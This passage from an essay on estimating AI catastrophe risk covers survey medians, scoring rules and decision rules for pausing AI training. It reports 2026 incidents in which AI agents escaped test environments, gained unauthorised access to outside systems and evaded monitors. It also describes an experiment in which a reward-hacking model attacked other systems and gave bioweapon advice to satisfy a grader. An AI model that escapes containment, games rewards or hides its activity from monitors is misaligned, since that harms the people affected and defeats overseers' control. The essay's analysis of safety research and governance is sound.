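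They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0 about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster may prefer to give a higher estimate. But a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting her average, not her highest figure. Suppose she is 90% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million and 10% sure that it is 10%. Her credence should be about 1%, which is 10,000 times the chance she thinks most likely but isn't an exaggeration. Readers would understand her estimate better if they knew that it came almost entirely from the 10% chance she gives to the higher figure.

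### Unreliable in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to think the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then spend their time among others who believe it. Many forecasters belong to circles that worry about extinction. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high number can be a way to show commitment. These suspicions are reasonable, but selection can also make the estimates too low, because people who think the work is too dangerous may leave it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

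They deliberately leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low. In their view, only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That may be a good rule for a liberal government, but it does not make a catastrophe any less likely. If no past cases, theory or track record can support an estimate of 10%, an estimate of 1 in a million is also unsupported.

A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that this affects its own conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk, and promise to argue for this elsewhere. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. They could defend it by comparing two policies without estimating the total risk, but they would still have to predict how companies, governments and AI systems would behave under each, with no better record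 to draw on than the people they criticise.

### What a median measures

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the median among AI researchers surveyed in December 2024. The models' answers varied much less, however. The middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while half of the researchers answered either 1% or less or 25% or more.

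The models' agreement is no reason to believe the 10% estimate. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had published. Human agreement can arise similarly. titotal describes how a well-known thinker's guess of 5% could spread until it seemed like the moderate position, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's published medians to influence later ones. Averaging many answers removes errors that people make independently, but not errors they share. The Cosmos Institute adds that bookmakers and insurers lose money when their figures are wrong, but nobody loses money over a bad estimate of extinction, whether it comes from one person or a thousand.

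Survey answers can also be averaged in more than one way. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%, the median is 5%, the mean is 19.2% and the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same wherever it occurs, is 3.7%. A reader who thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, while one who thinks the highest answer is a mistake might prefer one of the others. The 2023 survey's 5% is a median and its 16.2% is a mean, and the answers alone don't determine which to use.

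A Cosmos Institute essay compares the spread of estimates to cardiologists studying the same scans and putting a patient's risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Nobody would treat the average as a diagnosis. But we would expect cardiologists to agree because they can follow thousands of patients and see who falls ill. AI researchers have no comparable record of outcomes, and thoughtful people with little shared evidence can be expected to disagree. The essay concludes that estimates of AI doom contain no information about the world because no observation could prove them wrong. De Finetti said much the same of credences in general. The AI estimates lack a series of similar forecasts to score, and forecasts of smaller disasters, such as the LEAP panel's, could supply only part of one.

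Some people suggest using the numbers only as rankings. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (Stern, 2023) discusses Toby Ord's book, which puts the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. Stern, a data scientist, doubts that the values are well calibrated, but thinks they still show which dangers Ord considers more likely. Even a large error can leave a ranking unchanged. A 2022 calculation put the asteroid risk at about 1 in 300 million, 300 times lower than Ord's figure, which doesn't affect the order. But Stern would put AI much lower than Ord does, and nobody has a record of extinctions to test either ranking against. A ranking also doesn't show how much larger one danger is than another.

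A median works better as a measure of what people believe, though it leaves out those who refuse to give an estimate. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers in November 2026 about the risk of AI causing extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%, some researchers thought it was low, and others said, as Keynes would have, that too little was known to give any estimate.

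Respondents may also make different assumptions about what other people will do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the risk that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because people build the systems, and making them controllable is part of making a product that works. A commenter on Hanania's article added that some low estimates probably assume governments will step in. The LEAP panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

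Suppose two researchers agree that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act firmly. One is 95% sure that governments will act firmly, so her overall estimate is about 2%. The other puts the chance of that at only 10%, so his estimate is about 18%. They disagree only about what governments will do, but in a survey they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. A third researcher might answer 2%, like the first, but see no need for governments to act because she thinks AI will never become powerful.

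## Deciding whether to pause AI training without an agreed probability

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their AI training while they strengthened their safeguards. They did so without an agreed probability of an AI catastrophe. Published estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 50%.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI gave two reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Roughly, a model with such capabilities can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic acted after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Its testers had meant to keep the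 models off the internet, but someone had misconfigured the test environment.

The table covers the main pauses. The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The last row comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

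| Company | What it paused | What it did or required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Harder-to-escape training environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller trial runs, more evidence of good behaviour, and new security requirements |
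| Anthropic, summer | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Software that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation, and new rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI, until 1 October | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | Repairs to flaws that its own agents found when told to try to escape |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, so it can learn to cheat. It may also have tools that let it do damage while it learns.

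Neither company gave a probability of catastrophe in its statements on the August pauses. The percentages OpenAI published were test results. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's condition for ending its September pause was also based on confidence in safeguards. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

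On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review the case and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases.

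A safety case can organise the evidence, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no "unacceptable risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a critical model. Sherman Kent's colleagues agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility" while thinking of very different odds. Similarly, two managers might approve a training run as acceptably safe when one has a risk of 1 in 1,000 in mind and the other 1 in 20.

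### The number that a pause changes

If the managers did want a number, it would not be P(doom). A pause is worth its cost only if it reduces the risk enough, so they need the difference between two policy-conditional probabilities:

*p* = P(catastrophe if training continues) − P(catastrophe if training pauses).

P(doom) averages the risk if the company continues training and the risk if it pauses, much as the 40% risk of war in the Kennedy example averaged the risk after an air strike and the risk after a blockade. Suppose two advisers both put P(doom) at 10%. Ana thinks the risk is 10% whatever the company does, because a rival will build the same system. Ben thinks it is 15% if the company continues and 5% if it pauses, and that the company is equally likely to do either. The reduction in risk from pausing, *p*, is therefore zero for Ana and 10 percentage points for Ben, so Ana should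 oppose any pause with moderate drawbacks and Ben should support it.

As in the 2024 survey on nuclear policies, the two probabilities should reflect only the effects of a pause, not what a pause would reveal about existing danger. Companies tend to pause when something has gone wrong. Suppose the risk is 0.1% in an ordinary month, and that after an alarm it is 2% if training continues and 1% if it pauses. If companies pause after every alarm and at no other time, the risk will be 1% in months with a pause and 0.1% in months without one. Someone who compared those two figures would conclude that pausing makes training ten times as dangerous, when pausing after an alarm halves the risk.

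What the company does during the pause also matters. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees pacing as giving a laboratory enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. A company that waited two weeks and changed nothing would mostly postpone the danger. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios it wanted the time for real-time monitoring and stronger barriers around its test environments.

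Other companies' reactions affect *p* too. Suppose two companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 2%. If one pauses and removes its own risk, the total falls to 1%. But if the other rushes to take its customers and its own risk rises to 1.5%, the pause removes only about half a percentage point. If both pause, they remove almost 2 points. Anthropic distinguished between one company's choice to put safety before speed and coordination across the industry, and called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate. OpenAI later said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

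### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose an engineer warns in July that an agent has an 80% chance of escaping from a test environment by December. The company shuts the environment down, and nothing escapes. Her forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 she would have got for saying 50%. But 80% may have been the right probability of an escape if the company had ignored her. She could have avoided the bad score by saying "80% if the company changes nothing", but then nobody could have scored her forecast, because the company did change something.

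Sometimes people can still check what would have happened. During the September pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet, The Tribune reports, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws they used. If no agent ever escapes by those routes, that won't show the danger was imaginary.

Anthropic normally removes training environments in which a model can earn rewards by cheating. To see what would happen otherwise, it trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and, to satisfy an automated grader, it gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that removing these environments changes how models behave, but it does not measure how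 much doing so reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

Without evidence of this kind, a forecaster can excuse almost any failed forecast by saying that people acted on the warning. The commission that predicted an attack with a weapon of mass destruction by 2013 left room for this excuse, because it predicted the attack only if the world failed to act decisively.

Successful warnings can also make a good forecaster look inaccurate. Suppose she correctly warns that each of 100 separate events has a 30% chance of happening if the company does nothing, and the company then cuts each risk to 3%. About three of the events will happen instead of 30, and she will seem to have greatly overestimated the risks.

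### One choice under five rules

Suppose a pause costs 1, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and the pause removes a risk *p*. The units could be billions of dollars. The expected net gain from pausing is

1,000*p* − 1,

so pausing has the higher expected value if *p* is above 0.1%. If the evidence supports only an imprecise probability, with *p* anywhere from 0.01% to 2%, the net gain runs from −0.9 to +19. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that no risk remains after a pause. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

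| Rule | Advice here | Numbers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the range | Depends on the weights, but often to pause | The costs, the range, and a weight for each value in it |
| Maxmin | Pause | The costs and the range |
| Permit any act that is best on some probability in the range | Either | The costs and the range |
| Robust decision making | Look for a better option, such as a short pause with tests | The costs and a set of scenarios |
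| Precaution | Pause | None, but it needs a standard for which dangers to take seriously |

Averaging turns the range back into one probability. Treating all values between the limits as equally likely gives an average of about 1% and a net gain of about 9. Spreading the weight evenly over orders of magnitude instead gives about 0.38% and a gain of 2.8. But someone who puts 97% of the weight on the lowest value and 3% on the highest gets 0.07%, and should continue training. The evidence that left *p* uncertain may not justify any of these weights. Still, averaging can narrow a disagreement: if only the two extreme values are possible, the managers need only decide whether to give the higher one more than about 4.5% of the weight.

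Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the maxmin rule in 1989. It picks the act whose worst expected result is least bad, like the robust choice that Brown and Cox recommended for the two ports. Pausing brings a loss of 1 whatever *p* is, while continuing has an expected loss of up to 20, so the rule favours a pause. The rule also fits the usual answers to Ellsberg's urn, where people avoid bets with unknown odds. But it has to be applied to the full result of each act. If it were applied only to the gain over continuing, the worst case would be −0.9 for pausing and 0 for continuing, and the rule would favour continuing.

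The maxmin rule fails because it considers only the worst case. It would still require a pause if the range ran from zero to 0.11%, so one alarmist could decide the matter by raising the upper limit. The rule also does not always lead to caution. If a pause might let a careless rival take the lead and leave a risk as high as 3%, the worst expected loss from pausing would be 31, and the rule would require training to continue.

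Isaac Levi, who also doubted that people can predict their own choices while deliberating, would permit any act that is best on at least one probability in the range. Pausing is best when *p* is above 0.1% and continuing is best when it is below, so a company may do either. But suppose a half-measure costs 0.5 and removes 40% of the risk. It beats continuing only if *p* is above 0.125%, and beats a full pause only if *p* is below about 0.083%. No probability meets both conditions, so Levi's rule excludes the half-measure.

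But such a permissive rule can allow a wasteful series of choices. A company might spend 0.3 on equipment that is useful only during a pause, because pausing is best if *p* is 2%, and then decide to continue training, because continuing is best if *p* is 0.01%. It can defend each choice with a probability in the range, but the two choices together leave it 0.3 worse off than continuing from the start, whatever *p* is.

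Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making, in which analysts test each policy in many scenarios, find where it does badly, and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. They may also revise a policy to fix its weak points. Suppose the company could pause briefly, losing 0.2, and run tests that reveal whether *p* is 0.01% or 2%. If it is 0.01%, the company resumes training and has lost 0.2 instead of the 0.9 it would have lost with a full pause. If it is 2%, the company extends the pause and gains 19 after subtracting the full loss of 1 from pausing. OpenAI did something similar in August when it held back its largest run and used smaller ones to test its safeguards.

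The expected gain depends on how well the tests work. If they miss the danger half the time, the gain when *p* is 2% falls from 19 to 9.4. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as that in the summer's incidents. Analysts can also leave out an important scenario. When two policies fail in different scenarios, it is hard to choose between them without asking which scenario is more likely.

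A precautionary rule might require a company to stop training whenever a catastrophe is a credible possibility, and not to resume until it has shown that training is safe. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard worked somewhat like this, since OpenAI tightened controls before it knew whether Astra was critical. But nobody can rule out every catastrophe, so a strict version of the rule would never let training resume. It might also forbid a pause, if pausing could help a reckless rival. Avoiding these problems requires deciding which possibilities are credible enough to count, and that takes some judgement of how likely they are.

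### How small a probability can matter

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price tries to capture what is sensible about precaution. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The paper, which grew out of an earlier piece written with Matthew Connolly, criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday as fearmongering.

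Price bases his argument on how bad different mistakes would be. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one may be fatal, while criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. If wrongly dismissing a danger could kill everyone, he argues, people who want to dismiss it need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously. The night before *Challenger* launched, engineers warned that the cold could make its seals fail, and a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Managers overruled the engineers, which Price treats as an example of how not to respond to a safety team's warning.

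He suggests commercial flying as a crude guide to acceptable risk, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The expected-value rule gives a threshold that low only if a catastrophe would be 10 million times as bad as a pause, which isn't absurd. If a pause costs $1 billion, the catastrophe would have to cost $10 quadrillion, or $1.25 million for each of 8 billion people. It is harder to decide what in AI training corresponds to a single flight. If it is one training run, a risk of 1 in 10 million per run adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over a thousand runs.

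Investigating a danger can be justified at an even lower probability than pausing. If an investigation means a loss of 0.01 and would reveal and remove the danger, it is worthwhile in the example above at any probability over 1 in 100,000. So one can agree with Price that a risk deserves attention without agreeing to pause.

Price considers the objection that his principle could forbid almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth taking. Someone could oppose any project in the same way, by describing a big enough disaster. If the disaster would cause a loss of a quadrillion units, a probability of one in a trillion makes the expected loss 1,000 units. If you halve the probability, the objector can keep the expected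 loss the same by doubling the size of the disaster.

Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, but replies that decision-makers have to rely on experts to judge which dangers are serious. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers anyone who compares AI researchers to the mugger, but it relies on claimed probabilities whose justification is disputed, and it concerns the total risk rather than the part that a particular pause removes. Suppose P(doom) is 5% and a two-week pause removes one ten-thousandth of it. Then *p* is 0.0005%, and in the worked example the pause has an expected net loss of almost its full cost. Defending the pause by assuming a catastrophe a million times worse would be much closer to the mugger's argument.

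### Starting from destruction

Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories are another way to shift the burden of proof. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes their approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could save it. Most debates assume survival and ask what could go wrong. On a precautionary reading, people who want to continue training must explain which safeguard will work, and their opponents' failure to describe a convincing disaster no longer supports their case.

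The order of the questions should not change the answer, since the probabilities of survival and destruction must add up to 1. But the stories can help estimate what a pause would achieve. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Suppose a pause raises the chance that oversight works from 50% to 55% and changes nothing else. The risk falls to about 5.6%, so *p* is about 0.6%, and the net gain in the worked example is 5.25. The pause would break even if it improved oversight by 0.8 percentage points. The managers can then discuss how much a few weeks of work on monitoring would improve oversight, which they know more about than whether humanity will survive.

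Economists have asked how much risk humanity should accept in return for growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. They conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk could not be eliminated.

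The result depends on how much extra wealth can improve life. Suppose a year of life today is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and no amount of wealth could make a year worth more than 110. A gamble on AI is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below about 9%. If wealth could make a year worth 10,000, the gamble would be worthwhile at any risk below 99%. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that the planner may accept the danger if wealth can improve life without limit, though the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it.

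These models show how conclusions depend on *p*, but they don't estimate *p*. They also assume a planner who cares about everyone, whereas a company would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. If it would bear 1% of that loss, or 10 units out of 1,000, but all of the loss from a pause, then pausing would be worthwhile for the company only if *p* were above 10%. That threshold is a hundred times higher than society's, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the company.

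### Acting on causes

Bunge would have refused to estimate *p*. He wanted people to find out how disasters come about and use that knowledge to prevent them. An engineer who finds an unintended internet connection, for example, can close it without estimating a probability. Much of what the companies did in 2026 fits his advice. Anthropic found that it had relied on a single layer of defence in its tests, so it added others. In April, before the incidents, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put those back only after fixing them.

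Knowing how a failure could happen is often more useful than having a probability for it. A manager who learns that an agent can escape through a particular service knows what to repair, but couldn't work that out from a 2% risk estimate. A repair that takes almost no time or money is worth making however unlikely the failure is.

But the companies' repairs took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. OpenAI expects its staff to halt an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone must have judged that a missed attack was bad enough, and likely enough, to justify interrupting legitimate work. Anthropic let most of its reinforcement learning resume but kept some "high-risk" environments closed, which also required a judgement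 about where harm was more likely or more serious.

When OpenAI decided to resume training on 1 October, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not show that there was no route, and the word "trivially" implies a judgement of how likely agents were to find one. An external review earlier in the year had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

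Bunge could accept such judgements, because he let people call events likely in the everyday sense as long as they didn't attach numbers. These judgements are enough to decide which of two equally harmful flaws to fix first, if both are equally hard to fix, but not when to stop fixing flaws and resume training, because the company then has to compare the remaining danger with what it would lose by waiting another week. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as another week's delay, a company that resumes to get the better expected result is treating the risk that the week would remove as less than 0.1%. If it leaves that figure unstated, a colleague who thinks the week would remove a risk of 2% may never discover the disagreement.
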